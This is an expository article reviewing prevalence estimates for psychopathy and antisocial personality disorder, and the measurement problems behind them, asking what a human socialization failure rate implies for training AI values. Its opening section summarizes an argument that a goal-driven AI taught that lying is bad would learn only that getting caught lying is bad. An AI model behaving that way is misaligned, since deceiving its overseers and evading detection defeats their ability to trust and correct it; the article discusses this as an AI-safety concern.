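# How often human socialization fails, and whether such a failure rate would be acceptable in powerful AI systems

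## What counts as a failure of socialization, and how it is counted

Socialization is the process by which a child comes to know, accept and act on the values and rules of the surrounding society. Parents do much of this, and relatives, teachers, neighbors and other children do the rest. It works well enough for most people to live among strangers without robbing or hurting them, but it visibly fails with a minority. Psychiatrists, criminologists and developmental psychologists have spent decades trying to estimate the size of that minority. Their estimates differ widely, mostly because they counted different things.

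The same numbers matter to an argument about artificial intelligence. Companies try to give AI systems values by training them, and optimists cite human children as proof that a capable learner can be taught values. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) has a fictional optimist observe that roughly 100% of the minds anyone has met, human or artificial, are not ruthless sociopaths. Byrnes, who works on AI safety, replies that evolution gave people social instincts, and that an AI which learns by pursuing a goal would have none unless its programmers worked out how to add them. He argues that such a system, when taught that lying is bad, learns instead that getting caught lying is bad. The optimist's figure is also a little too high for humans. If one or two people in a hundred grow up with no regard for others despite their instincts and upbringing, the human example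 is also a warning, and how serious a warning depends on the rate. Whether a human rate applies to machines at all is a separate dispute.

### Knowing, caring and acting

Some people never learn the rules. Others know the rules but feel nothing when they break them, and others feel bad but break them anyway because they are drunk, angry or impatient. In *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation*, Kochanska and Aksan (2006) similarly divide a child's conscience into moral cognition (understanding the rules and the consequences of breaking them), moral emotion (chiefly guilt) and moral conduct. They used three studies of about 100 families each, which together covered the first six years of life. Emotion and conduct were only moderately related, so the child who is most upset after breaking something is not reliably the one who leaves forbidden toys alone. In a statistical model of children's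 behavior at ages two and three, guilt and rule-keeping were separate factors, and the factors explained less than half of the variation in any single measure.

Children also obey for different reasons. Kochanska and Aksan distinguish "committed compliance", where the child eagerly takes up what the parent wants, from compliance that lasts only as long as the parent keeps up the pressure. Children who showed more committed compliance behaved better when nobody was watching. Grusec and Goodnow (1994), in *Impact of Parental Discipline Methods on the Child's Internalization of Values*, describe two steps. The child has to perceive the parent's message accurately and then accept it, so a child can understand the message and still reject it.

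Psychopathy, a personality pattern of shallow emotion, lack of remorse, manipulation and impulsive or antisocial conduct, is the sharpest adult test of the difference between knowing what is right and caring about it. Psychiatrists once called it "moral insanity", as if the moral sense were missing. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants to test whether psychopathic people judge moral questions differently. In some studies, people decided whether to harm one person to save several. In others, they ranked reasons for and against a hard choice, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Psychopathy correlated with unusual answers at .16 on the first kind of task and .10 on the second, which means it accounted for less than 3% of the variation in answers on either.

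Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) state the stronger conclusion in their title, *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*. They gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men, and found no difference between the groups. Fourteen men is a very small sample, and the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The wording was also odd for a study of moral judgment, because asking "Would you" do it invites people to predict their own conduct more than to judge right and wrong. Tassy, Deruelle, Mancini and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, measured choice and judgment separately and found that psychopathic traits were associated with different choices but not different judgments.

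Cima and colleagues cite older experiments that found the opposite. Psychopathic adults typically rated wearing pajamas to a restaurant and hitting the waiter as equally forbidden, which suggests that they had missed the difference between breaking a convention and injuring someone. A modest version of the slogan still holds. Psychopathic people know most of what everyone else knows about right and wrong, and their larger defect is in caring about it. Mealey, in *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy*, quotes an apt 1976 description of a person who is aware of the gap between his behavior and what society expects but is neither guided nor disturbed by it.

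Value transmission, the passing of values from parents and society to a new person, therefore has to mean that the values guide the person's conduct, not just that the person knows them. Severe socialization failure means lasting disregard for the rights and welfare of others in someone who had the chance to learn otherwise. "Lasting" excludes a teenager who shoplifts for a year and stops. Requiring a chance to learn excludes people who never encountered the values, but this condition also causes considerable problems, which are discussed later.

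The definition is close to psychiatric usage but somewhat narrower. *Classification and Definition of Antisocial Personality Disorder* (2022), a chapter in the *Textbook of Antisocial Personality Disorder*, traces the official wording back to 1952. The American manual of 1968 described antisocial people as "basically unsocialized". The current international manual, ICD-11, includes a trait called dissociality, which centers on disregard for "social obligations and conventions" and for other people's rights and feelings. The definition used here is narrower because it does not count someone who flouts conventions but harms nobody as a severe failure.

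The idea also exists outside modern psychiatry. In *The Case for Parental Licensure*, the psychologist David Lykken (1998) retells a finding of the anthropologist Jane Murphy, who worked among Yupik speakers in northwest Alaska. They had a word, *kunlangeta*, for a man who repeatedly lies, cheats and steals, and who ignores reprimands however often the others bring him before the elders. Such a man plainly knows the rules. The Yupik speakers applied the word to one person among 499, or 0.2%. With only one case in a group that small, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 1%.

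### Four ways of counting

Nobody has measured severe socialization failure directly in a whole population. Researchers use four substitutes.

One measure is a personality score. The standard instrument is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), on which a trained rater scores 20 items from an interview and files, for a total between 0 and 40. A score of 30 usually counts as psychopathy. A 12-item screening version, the PCL:SV, has a usual cut-off of 18. The psychologist Robert Hare developed the checklist on prisoners, and its items reflect that. They include juvenile delinquency and revoked parole, on which someone the police never caught will score low. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García et al., 2021) points out that the checklist gives more weight to crime than did the work of the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, its main inspiration. Cleckley thought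 that many psychopaths commit no crimes and that many criminals are not psychopaths.

Another substitute is a diagnosis, antisocial personality disorder (ASPD). The American manual, DSM-5, requires an adult to show at least three of seven signs: repeated lawbreaking, deceit, impulsivity, aggressiveness, recklessness about safety, irresponsibility over work or money, and lack of remorse. There must also be evidence of conduct disorder, a childhood pattern of serious misbehavior, before age 15. Of the 99 combinations of signs that suffice, 42 leave out lack of remorse, so a person who feels real guilt can receive the diagnosis. Two people can qualify without having any of the seven signs in common. The diagnosis therefore depends more on how people act than on whether they care about others. However, Gary, Bienvenu and colleagues, in *Antisocial Personality Disorder*, a Johns Hopkins clinical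 guide, stress that isolated criminal acts are not enough without a pervasive pattern across different parts of life.

Criminal records are the third substitute. Researchers who use them usually look for persistent offenders, people who offend repeatedly over years, and each study sets its own threshold for "repeatedly". The last substitute is recidivism, a return to crime after an earlier sentence. The rate depends on whether researchers count new arrests, new convictions or new prison terms. The same group of released prisoners has a different rate under each measure, because many arrests don't lead to a conviction and many convictions don't lead to prison.

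Adding the four percentages together would be a mistake, because one man can score 31 on the checklist, have the diagnosis, hold a dozen convictions and return to prison within a year, and the sum would count him four times. But the overlap is far from complete. Sanz-García and colleagues report that 15.7% of male prisoners in the North American norms for the PCL-R reached the cut-off of 30. The pooled figure among homicide offenders was 27.8%, so most of them were not psychopaths by this test either.

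Ranking the percentages is also misleading, because each is a share of a different group. Suppose 2% of a population goes to prison at some point and half of those people go back. The recidivism rate is 50%, but the returning prisoners make up 1% of the population, the same share as psychopaths if the psychopathy rate is 1%.

### Prevalence and cut-offs

Rates also depend on the period they cover. All the rates for whole populations are base rates, meaning the share of everyone who has a given trait or outcome. For conditions, the usual word is prevalence. The US National Institute of Mental Health's *What is Prevalence?* defines point prevalence as the proportion of a population that has a characteristic at a specific moment, and period prevalence as the proportion that has it at any time during some interval, often the past 12 months. Lifetime prevalence is the proportion that has ever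 had it.

The point and lifetime figures would nearly agree for a trait that never changes, but they can differ widely for conduct. If 5% of people go through a spell of persistent offending that lasts, on average, a fifth of adult life, a survey on any given day would find about 1% of adults in one. The 5% figure measures how often an upbringing is followed by such a spell, while the 1% figure measures how many active offenders a society has to live with at once.

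The failure rate also depends on how bad a person has to be to count as a failure. Sanz-García and colleagues review several lines of research and conclude that psychopathy is a maladaptive variant of normal personality, with no natural gap between those who have it and those who do not. Lykken describes socialization as a whole as a bell curve, with most people in the middle, a few saintly people at the high end and rather more criminals at the low end. Anyone counting failures on such a curve has to choose a cutoff.

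The arithmetic is easiest on the normal distribution, the standard bell curve. Its spread is measured in standard deviations, and the share of people who lie more than *z* standard deviations above the mean is

$$P(Z>z)=1-\Phi(z),$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share below that point. For *z* = 2 the result is 2.3%, and for *z* = 2.5 it is 0.6%. Half a standard deviation is a small step on the scale, and it removes almost three quarters of the cases without changing anybody's character. The tail is just as sensitive to the position of the whole curve. If the average rose by half a standard deviation and the first line stayed where it was, the share beyond it would go from 2.3% to 6.7%.

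Real scores need not follow the normal curve, but they behave similarly. With a cut-off of 30, 27.8% of homicide offenders count as psychopaths, and with a cut-off of 25, 34.4% do. Cima and colleagues used 26, and their psychopathic group averaged about 27, so some of those men would have fallen below the usual cut-off of 30. The choice of instrument can affect the rate even more than the cut-off. For the general population, Sanz-García and colleagues give a pooled rate of 1.2% in studies that used the PCL-R and its versions and 5.4% in studies that used other instruments.

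### Who the counts miss, and whom they wrongly include

Suppose everyone agreed on an instrument and a cut-off. The counts would still go wrong, and in both directions.

Undetected offending makes counts from official records too low. Lykken cites prison surveys in Wisconsin and New Jersey in which the typical inmate reported about 12 property or violent crimes in the year before he went to prison. These men were eventually caught, but the surveys show that a person can commit many crimes before anyone stops him. Some offenders probably avoid prison altogether, though the surveys can't show how many. Asking victims captures only some of the missing crime. Lykken notes that the American victim survey undersamples homeless people, people in hospital or jail, and residents of the neighborhoods where interviewers least like to go. These groups are also among the people most exposed to crime.

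Crime records miss people who follow the rules out of fear of punishment but do not share the values behind them. Kochanska and Aksan could identify such cases in small children by watching what a child did with a forbidden object when no adult was supervising. Criminologists working from records cannot do that with adults. A man who would steal if he thought he could get away with it, but never thinks so, has a clean record and looks like a success. Kochanska and Aksan assert that inner guidance is by far the most effective way to make people follow shared rules, more so than police and courts. That may be right, but crime figures alone cannot establish it, since they come from societies that have both. Better evidence comes from places and positions where enforcement is weak.

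The remaining error makes the count of failures too high. Lykken describes Rosa Lee, a woman in Washington whose life the reporter Leon Dash covered in a newspaper series. She had shoplifted since she was about ten, and she taught her grandson to shoplift when he was about the same age. If the boy later turns up in court records, a researcher will probably count him as a failure of socialization. But value transmission worked in his case, because he learned the bad values that an adult he depended on set out to teach him.

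The 1952 American psychiatric manual distinguished the "antisocial reaction", for people with no loyalty to any person, group or code, from the "dyssocial reaction", for people who had lived all their lives "in an abnormal moral environment". The 1968 manual merged the two. Under the current criteria, a clinician looks at what a person has done and does not have to consider what his parents taught him.

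Lykken distinguished psychopaths, whose inborn temperament makes them hard for almost any parent to socialize, from sociopaths, who have more ordinary temperaments but incompetent parents. He thought sociopaths were far more numerous and estimated that there were 5 million or more in the United States. He started from the 5.5 million people who were in prison or jail, on probation or on parole at the end of 1996. That count doesn't distinguish between people whose parents taught them nothing, people whose parents taught them to steal, and people who resisted good parents. Only the last group is clearly a severe failure of socialization.

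The requirement that a person "had the chance to learn otherwise" doesn't sort these cases, because no one can say who had the chance. Rosa Lee had eight children. Six grew up much as she had, and two found role models outside the home and became self-supporting family men. Those two may show that all eight had the chance. But Lykken thinks the two were born with temperaments that made them easy to socialize, in which case the other six never had quite the same chance. *Socializing Children*, by Grusec and Davidov, says the psychologist Judith Rich Harris caused a stir in their field by claiming that groups outside the family influence children's socialization more than parents do. If Harris is right, a child of honest parents on a street run by thieves may also have learned what the people around him were teaching.

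## Psychopathy in the general population

Psychopathy is the psychiatric or psychological category closest to severe socialization failure, because its description includes a lack of remorse and concern for others. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to estimate how many people outside prisons and clinics are psychopathic. Their estimates range from 0% to 21% of the people tested, and much of that variation comes from differences between the tests.

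### What the checklists score

A rater using the PCL-R scores each of the 20 items 2 if it applies to the person, 1 if it may apply and 0 if it does not. The usual cut-off is 30 out of 40, or three quarters of the maximum. The 12 items of the PCL:SV are scored the same way, and its cut-off is 18 out of 24, also three quarters. Researchers also use a lower cut-off for "subclinical" psychopathy, a high level of the traits that falls short of the full pattern. This cut-off is 25 on the PCL-R and 13, just over half the maximum, on the PCL:SV.

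Household surveys use the short version because a rater can complete it without seeing the person's criminal record. According to *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others*, the interview covers schooling, work, psychiatric history, family, marriage, youth misconduct and adult antisocial behavior.

Hare took most of his items from Cleckley, who described the psychopath in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) as charming, calm and apparently sane, but unable to love anyone or feel ashamed. Cleckley's psychopath also lies easily and follows no plan in life.

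Hare added a lot of weight for crime. Five of his items cover poor control of temper, early behavior problems, juvenile delinquency, revoked release and variety of crimes. Someone who scores zero on all five can reach the cutoff of 30 only with full marks on each of the other 15, so Cleckley's law-abiding psychopath will nearly always fall below it. Lack of remorse, shallow emotion, callousness and refusal to accept responsibility are worth eight points together, so a person with none of them could in theory score 32. Few people would, because the traits tend to go together. Still, Hare and a colleague have argued that any procedure for identifying psychopathy should look for high scores on every group of traits. Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022) built this into their own definitions in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*.

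Two rival models, one by the psychologist Scott Lilienfeld and the other by Christopher Patrick, leave crime out of the definition of psychopathy and treat it as a possible consequence. They add fearlessness and social confidence, which are often useful. This may be closer to Cleckley's description, but it makes failures of socialization harder to count, because a fearless, confident person who treats others well will still score some points for psychopathy.

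### Counting outside prison

In the best-known household survey, Coid, Yang, Ullrich and colleagues (2009) used the PCL:SV to assess 638 people in Britain aged 16 to 74. They put the prevalence of psychopathy at 0.6% (95% interval 0.2% to 1.6%), which corresponds to about four people in the sample. They used a cut-off of 13, which other researchers call subclinical, instead of the usual 18 that researchers apply to prisoners. The rate at the usual cut-off therefore can't be higher than 0.6% in this survey, and it is probably lower.

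European prisoners tend to score lower on the checklist than North American ones. This may be because the items fit Europeans less well, which would justify using the lower cut-off for them. But European upbringing may instead suppress some of the traits, in which case the lower scores are real. Researchers have not settled which explanation is right.

For a broader estimate, *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* pooled 16 samples with 11,497 people from seven countries. The overall rate was 4.5%, but the rates for different groups and tests were far apart:

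| Group or test | Pooled rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 samples | 4.5% | 1.6 to 7.9% |
| PCL-R and its versions | 1.2% | 0 to 3.7% |
| Other instruments | 5.4% | 1.9 to 9.5% |
| Community samples | 1.9% | 0 to 5.0% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7 to 10.6% |
| Employees of organizations | 12.9% | 3.2 to 24.7% |
| Men | 7.9% | 1.6 to 15.8% |
| Women | 2.9% | 0.5 to 5.9% |

These intervals are very wide for so many people. If one team had drawn all 11,497 at random from one population and given them one test, the interval around 4.5% would run from about 4.1% to 4.9%. The actual interval is some eight times as wide because the samples disagree with one another. Statisticians measure such disagreement with *Q*, a total that would come to about *k* − 1 if *k* samples differed only by chance, and they express the excess as a share:

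$$I^2=\frac{Q-(k-1)}{Q}=\frac{575.22-15}{575.22}\approx 97.4\%$$

Nearly all the variation between the samples comes from real differences in who took part and how the researchers tested them. An average of such different results is hard to interpret and isn't the rate in any actual population.

Some of the high rates follow almost directly from the scoring rules. Several teams counted a person as psychopathic if their questionnaire score was more than two standard deviations above the average of a norm group. If scores follow a bell curve, that rule picks out 2.3% of the norm group, regardless of how its members treat other people. The 21% rate comes from a study of 261 purchasing professionals in Australia that set the cutoff at only one and a half standard deviations above average, which 6.7% of people would exceed on a bell curve. These employees did score high, but that doesn't show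 that a fifth of them have no conscience.

The student samples have similar problems. They make up seven of the 16 samples and 4,706 of the people, and none of them used a PCL cut-off. In a Canadian study of 427 students, anyone who scored at least 3 on eight of 16 questionnaire items counted as psychopathic, and 12% did. The meta-analysis suggests that choice of degree might explain part of the high student rate, since business students score higher on psychopathic traits than psychology students. But most participants in every student sample were women, who generally score lower than men, and this should have lowered the rate. A lenient questionnaire seems a more likely explanation than psychopathy being more common among students.

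Researchers gave students questionnaires but never the PCL, so the effect of the test is hard to separate from the effect of the sample. When the meta-analysis included both in one statistical model, the type of sample still made a clear difference, while the effect of the type of test fell just short of significance. The data therefore can't quite show that the PCL gives the true rate and questionnaires inflate it.

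The 1.2% rate is also based on limited evidence. The four studies listed with a PCL cut-off cover 1,579 people. One studied 203 managers and executives, who may well score higher than average. Another studied 224 Canadian men but excluded those with borderline or antisocial personality disorder, which removed many of the men most likely to reach the cut-off.

The 2022 Spanish study found a lower rate. Sanz-García and colleagues gave 682 adults a standard personality inventory that measures 30 traits. They used the main theories of psychopathy to write six definitions, each a combination of traits such as low altruism, low straightforwardness and high impulsivity. A trait counted if the person was at least one standard deviation from the average in the psychopathic direction. For most of the definitions, clinical psychopathy required 75% of the listed traits, to match a score of 30 out of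 40, and subclinical psychopathy required 60%. About 0.55% of the sample (roughly four people) met the clinical standard, and 1.65% (roughly 11 people) met the subclinical one. Men and women did not differ significantly, but with only about four clinical cases, the study was unlikely to detect a difference.

All six definitions gave low rates, which is reassuring because the theories behind them differ substantially. But the method compares people with the average of their own sample, so if every adult in Spain became equally more callous, the rate would stay the same. The study shows how rarely the traits occur together in one person, but gives little information about how callous people are in absolute terms.

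Together, the community samples and the stricter tests support a rate of around 1%, and reviews such as *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths* give the same figure. The evidence doesn't rule out a rate of about 0.5% or 3%. The headline figure of 4.5% deserves much less weight.

### Prisoners

Psychopathy is much more common in prison, but the rate there also varies. In figures Hare published in 1991, a quarter of 1,200 men in Canadian prisons scored 30 or higher, and reviews still quote 25% as the rate among prisoners in general. The 15.7% in the later norms came from 5,408 American men, and the rate rose to 19% when other researchers excluded the 543 men with incomplete ratings. Among women in the North American norms, the rate was 10.3%. In England and Wales, a nationally representative survey of prisoners in 1997 found that 7.7% of men and 1.9% of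 women scored 30 or higher.

The rate among American men in prison is about 13 times the pooled PCL rate outside prison. Part of that gap is circular, because committing crimes both puts people in prison and raises their scores on the checklist.

Household surveys leave out prisoners, but this changes the total very little. If one adult in 200 is in prison and 16% of prisoners reach the cut-off, prisoners add only 0.08 percentage points to the rate for all adults. If 1.2% of adults outside prison also reach it, there are about 15 psychopathic people outside prison for every one inside. If the rate outside at the strict cut-off is really 0.1%, which is consistent with the British survey, the two groups are about the same size. Whether prisons hold a small fraction of psychopathic people or about half of them therefore depends on the rate outside prison, which nobody has measured well.

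### What has failed in these people

Cima and colleagues' claim that psychopaths know right from wrong is less certain than their title suggests. In eight of the 11 dilemmas about harming one person to benefit others, the psychopathic men were more willing than the other groups to cause the harm. The gap was between 20 and 40 percentage points in four of those eight. The study included too few psychopathic men to determine whether gaps of this size were due to chance.

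The researchers also worried that the men might be lying, so they added a questionnaire that asked directly how important it is to keep promises or not to steal. The groups again gave similar answers. This is a weak safeguard, because a liar can easily guess which answers the researchers would approve of. The evidence on caring is a little firmer. In a laboratory stress test, the stress hormone cortisol rose in the healthy men and the non-psychopathic offenders but did not rise significantly in the psychopathic offenders.

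In the older experiments, an interviewer described acts that hurt someone and acts that broke a convention, and asked whether each would still be wrong if the rules allowed it. Most people, including young children, say that hitting would still be wrong but wearing the wrong clothes would not. Psychopathic adults treated both kinds of act as equally wrong. Cima and colleagues point out that the stories were written for children, and that young people with psychopathic traits made the opposite mistake, calling most of the acts permissible. A general failure to understand morality should not produce opposite mistakes in young people and adults.

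Prisoners who want to look reformed have a reason to call every act morally wrong. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) removed that incentive by telling offenders in advance that exactly half of the acts were morally wrong and the other half only broke a convention. Offenders with higher total psychopathy scores sorted the acts no worse than the others.

*Psychopaths and blame* objects that this instruction made the answers more honest but also made the task easier. People who know that half of the acts are moral violations can answer many of the questions correctly by remembering how others talk about such acts. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the answers, as one would expect if people were solving the task like a puzzle. Although the total checklist score made no difference, offenders who scored higher on its emotional items did worse. That fits the idea that psychopathic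 people use reasoning to make up for a missing feeling, much as a color-blind driver can tell traffic lights apart by their position.

Ordinary moral dilemmas may also test the wrong kind of harm. Most involve killing or injuring somebody, which a person can reason about from general principles. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* separated physical harm from emotional distress and found that people in the community with more psychopathic traits judged causing distress differently. According to the theory behind the experiment, a child who snatches a toy and sees the other child cry finds this unpleasant and becomes less inclined to snatch. If the crying doesn't bother him, he can still learn from adults that snatching is forbidden, but he misses the lesson that would have made him want to stop. Callous-unemotional traits (low guilt and empathy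 in a child) are partly inherited, so this kind of learning may fail even in a good home.

*Beyond Trolleyology* reports a further experiment, which tested whether psychopathic people misunderstand society's moral standards or understand them but don't share them. Researchers gave American online workers a set of moral dilemmas and asked some whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others whether society would. Misunderstanding should make psychopathic people's answers equally unusual under both questions, while understanding the standards but not sharing them should make only their personal answers unusual. The results suggested that both explanations are partly true. The participants were ordinary workers who varied in psychopathic traits, so the finding may not apply to people above a clinical cut-off.

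A total score can also hide differences that matter. *Rational, emotional, or both?* found that different components of psychopathy predict opposite moral decisions. Opposite effects of similar size would nearly cancel in the total, which may partly explain why Marshall and colleagues found such weak links between psychopathy and moral judgment when they pooled the research. *Rational, emotional, or both?* also cites evidence that psychopathic people find moral conflicts less unpleasant than other people do. They can react to a threat when they are paying attention to it, but they do not seem to carry emotional information into later decisions.

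These experiments are consistent with the modest version of the slogan. Psychopathic people seem to lack the discomfort that makes other people follow a rule, but in some of them its absence also makes it less clear to them why certain rules matter more than others. If this is right, societies teach the content of their values more reliably than the prevalence figures suggest, and most of the failures come later, when a value has to start guiding conduct.

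### Whether psychopathy is one thing, and how dangerous it is

Some critics think counting psychopaths is misguided because no natural gap separates them from everyone else, and they are right about the gap. Statisticians have searched the psychopathy scores of thousands of prisoners for a hidden boundary, and the results favored a continuum. *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, by Gillespie, Jones and Garofalo, reviews the evidence and adds that psychopathic traits are associated with much the same behavior in the community as in prison.

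The 1% figure can still be useful, just as a count of people over a certain height can be. But many people just below the cutoff have most of the same traits, and society has to live with them too.

The philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and his colleagues have raised a sharper objection, questioning whether psychopathic people are especially dangerous at all. Gillespie and colleagues describe this side of the dispute as holding that the dangerous psychopath is more clinical lore than fact, and that the diagnosis adds little to predictions of risk or plans for treatment. Skeptics also complain that films and a few notorious murderers have shaped what people expect. Their best technical argument is that some of the tests count past antisocial behavior, including crimes, as a symptom, so the scores would predict new crimes even if the personality traits contributed nothing.

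Gillespie and colleagues conducted an umbrella review (a review of existing reviews) that combined 17 results from 10 meta-analyses, covering about 77,000 people. They found a correlation of .284 between psychopathy and dangerousness, with a 95% interval from .233 to .336. Leaving out any single result barely changed the correlation. They call psychopathy one of the strongest predictors of dangerousness among mental disorders.

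The correlation is moderate and accounts for about 8% of the variation in dangerousness. Gillespie and colleagues also express it as a gap of 0.59 standard deviations between a more psychopathic group and a less psychopathic one. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size means that about 72% of the more psychopathic group would be more dangerous than the average member of the other group. "Dangerousness" here covered violent and sexual reoffending, but also general reoffending, breaches of prison rules and aggression in laboratory games.

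The umbrella review only partly resolves the objection that crimes are counted twice. The link was stronger with self-report questionnaires, some of which leave crime out of the definition, than with clinical ratings. This could mean that the traits matter in themselves, but some of the studies also measured aggression by self-report. People who are frank about being callous are probably also frank about getting into fights, which alone would strengthen the correlation. A better test would measure how well the emotional items alone predict violence recorded by someone else.

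Larsen's wider doubt is about the diagnosis itself, and it has considerable support. Psychopathy as the PCL-R defines it never became an official diagnosis. DSM-5 includes only antisocial personality disorder, which depends more on conduct, and an alternative model that treats psychopathy as a variant of that disorder. Researchers still disagree over whether fearlessness or crime belongs in the definition. Because specialists can't agree on what psychopathy consists of, readers have reason to be cautious about the claim that 1% of people have it.

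Sanz-García and colleagues offer a practical reply, which is to count psychopaths under every serious definition and trust only the results that all the counts share. In their Spanish sample, very few people combined most of the traits under any of the definitions. A skeptic could accept this result without accepting the diagnosis, since it doesn't prove that psychopathy is a single disorder with a single cause. Conduct matters more than the name in a count of socialization failures, so a man who feels no remorse and keeps harming people belongs in it whether or not psychiatrists keep the word "psychopath". People who score high on the traits but have never done anyone much harm are harder to classify. Cleckley would have called some of them psychopaths, but most of them would not count under the definition of severe socialization failure used here.

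## Antisocial personality disorder in the United States

Around 1% of people outside prison count as psychopathic on the stricter tests. Antisocial personality disorder (ASPD) is several times as common, mainly because the diagnosis depends more on what people have done than on how they feel about it. American researchers have also looked for ASPD in far larger samples than anyone has tested for psychopathy, so chance affects the ASPD figures much less, but they are harder to interpret.

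### Qualifying for the diagnosis

DSM-5 requires conduct disorder before age 15 and at least three of the seven adult signs since then. The person must also be at least 18, and the behavior must also occur outside episodes of schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Conduct disorder requires at least three behaviors within a year from a separate list of 15, which includes bullying, fire-setting, theft, truancy and running away from home. Only 25% to 40% of children with conduct disorder develop ASPD, according to *The clinical course of antisocial behaviors in men and women* (Ehlers, Schuckit and colleagues, 2022).

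A man who stole from shops, skipped school and started fights at 13 might, at 30, keep getting arrested for drug possession, drive drunk and be unable to hold a job. His childhood behavior and three adult signs (lawbreaking, recklessness and irresponsibility) would qualify him for the diagnosis. But if he is ashamed of all this, loves his children and is bad at conning people, he would score low on the emotional items of the psychopathy checklist.

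A woman who charms and cheats her business partners without remorse may not meet the criteria for ASPD, though Cleckley would probably have called her a psychopath. If she behaved well as a child, she can't receive the diagnosis, whatever she does as an adult. Even with a bad childhood record, she would need at least one more sign besides deceit and lack of remorse.

### One adult in four

The largest recent count comes from NESARC-III, a US government survey of drinking, drug use and mental disorders. Interviewers questioned 36,309 adults face to face in 2012 and 2013. *The Epidemiology of Antisocial Behavioral Syndromes in Adulthood* (Goldstein, Chou et al., 2017) reports that 4.3% had ASPD. Another 20.3% had enough of the adult signs for a diagnosis but had not had conduct disorder before age 15. Researchers call this adulthood antisocial behavioral syndrome, which is not a DSM-5 diagnosis.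 Both figures are lifetime rates, and together they cover about one in four American adults.

The same interviews give a "failure rate" of 4.3% or 24.6%, depending on whether antisocial behavior in childhood is required. One reason to require it is that someone who was already cruel and dishonest at 12 may never have absorbed the values around him, while someone who started behaving that way at 20 may have absorbed them and later lost them, or faced new temptations.

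The evidence for a real boundary at age 15 is weak, though. *Three-Year Follow-Up of Syndromal Antisocial Behavior in Adults* (Goldstein and Grant, 2009) used an earlier round of the survey, which had identified 1,154 people with ASPD and 4,196 with only the adult pattern. Over the next three years, the people with ASPD had 2.1 times the other group's odds of reporting two or more antisocial acts. The ratio fell to 1.3 after the researchers adjusted for age, income, other disorders and similar differences. It fell to 1.1, which could easily be chance, when they also adjusted for the number of antisocial symptoms each person had already shown since 15. Goldstein and Grant conclude that the groups differ modestly in degree and not in kind. The last adjustment may go too far, because an early start could itself lead people to show more of those symptoms.

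Memory blurs the line further. Interviewers ask people of 50 what they did before they were 15, and anyone who has forgotten moves from the 4.3% to the 20.3%. Even the adult questions don't always get the same answers twice. In the earlier survey, agreement between repeated interviews was 0.67 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a share *p* of people get the diagnosis each time, the probability that someone diagnosed once will be diagnosed again is

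$$p+\kappa(1-p)=0.043+0.67\times 0.957\approx 0.68.$$

About a third of the people diagnosed with ASPD in one interview would therefore not be diagnosed in the other, and a similar number would be diagnosed only in the other. The total can be fairly accurate even when many individual diagnoses are wrong.

NESARC-III is also a poor measure of how many people lack a conscience. As *Associations of Harsh Physical Punishment and Child Maltreatment in Childhood* explains, interviewers asked about remorse only if a person already had three of the other six signs. Lack of remorse could therefore never be the sign that qualified someone for the diagnosis, and nobody can work out from these interviews how many Americans feel no remorse.

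A quarter of American adults meet the adult pattern, but it requires only three kinds of bad behavior at any time since age 15, and many of these people stopped long ago. They should not all be counted as severe failures of socialization. Using the 4.3% as a minimum is somewhat arbitrary, though, because many people just outside it have done much the same things.

### People the interviewers didn't reach

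The survey covers civilians outside institutions, so it misses everyone in prison or jail, where ASPD is very common. Including them would raise the national rates only slightly. If 1% of adults were locked up, which is close to the American figure at the time, and 40% of them had ASPD, including them would raise the ASPD rate from 4.3% to about 4.7%. If every other prisoner had the adult pattern, the rate of that pattern would rise from 20.3% to 20.7%. Most people who have ever been to prison have since been released, so interviewers could reach them at home.

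People who avoid interviewers may be a bigger problem. Goldstein and Grant say that people with ASPD are hard to find and uncooperative, especially when they are avoiding creditors, former spouses or the police. The rate of ASPD among people who don't take part is unknown, but if a fifth of those approached never took part and had ASPD at twice the rate of those who did, a measured 4.3% would really be about 5.2%.

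The 40% figure for prisoners comes from *Mental and physical health morbidity among people in prisons* (Favril, Rich and colleagues, 2024), a review of meta-analyses. It gives a lifetime rate of 40.4% (45.8% for men and 27.2% for women), based on 28 samples with 13,844 prisoners in rich countries. Its data on ASPD are old, because Favril and colleagues re-analyzed the surveys that Fazel and Danesh had pooled in *Serious mental disorder in 23000 prisoners* (2002), and they write that this work needs updating. The rates also vary so much between samples that Favril and colleagues calculate that the result of a new prison survey could plausibly fall anywhere from 0.8% to 80%.

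The rate of ASPD among male prisoners is still about three times the 15.7% of American male prisoners who reached the usual cut-off for psychopathy. If the two sets of prisoners are comparable, at least two thirds of male prisoners with ASPD do not reach that cut-off.

### Earlier surveys and other countries

Earlier American estimates of ASPD mostly fall between 3% and 5%, according to Goldstein and Grant. Estimates of the adult pattern have varied much more. In the sample Goldstein and Grant followed, first interviewed in 2001 and 2002, 12.1% had the adult pattern before statistical weighting, and 3.3% had ASPD. A decade later, the figure for the adult pattern was 20.3%. American crime fell during those years, so the rise seems more likely to reflect differences in the interviews than a surge of bad behavior.

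*Prevalence of personality disorders in the general adult population in Western countries* (Volkert, Gablonski and Rabung, 2018) pooled seven studies of ASPD and found an average rate of 3.05%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.10% to 4.16%. The NESARC-III rate is slightly above that interval. The review drew on surveys from the United States, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, Australia and Turkey, which used different interviews and questionnaires. Differences between the studies, rather than chance, accounted for 98% of the variation in the ASPD results. The Turkish survey, which gave a questionnaire to 774 people, raised the average.

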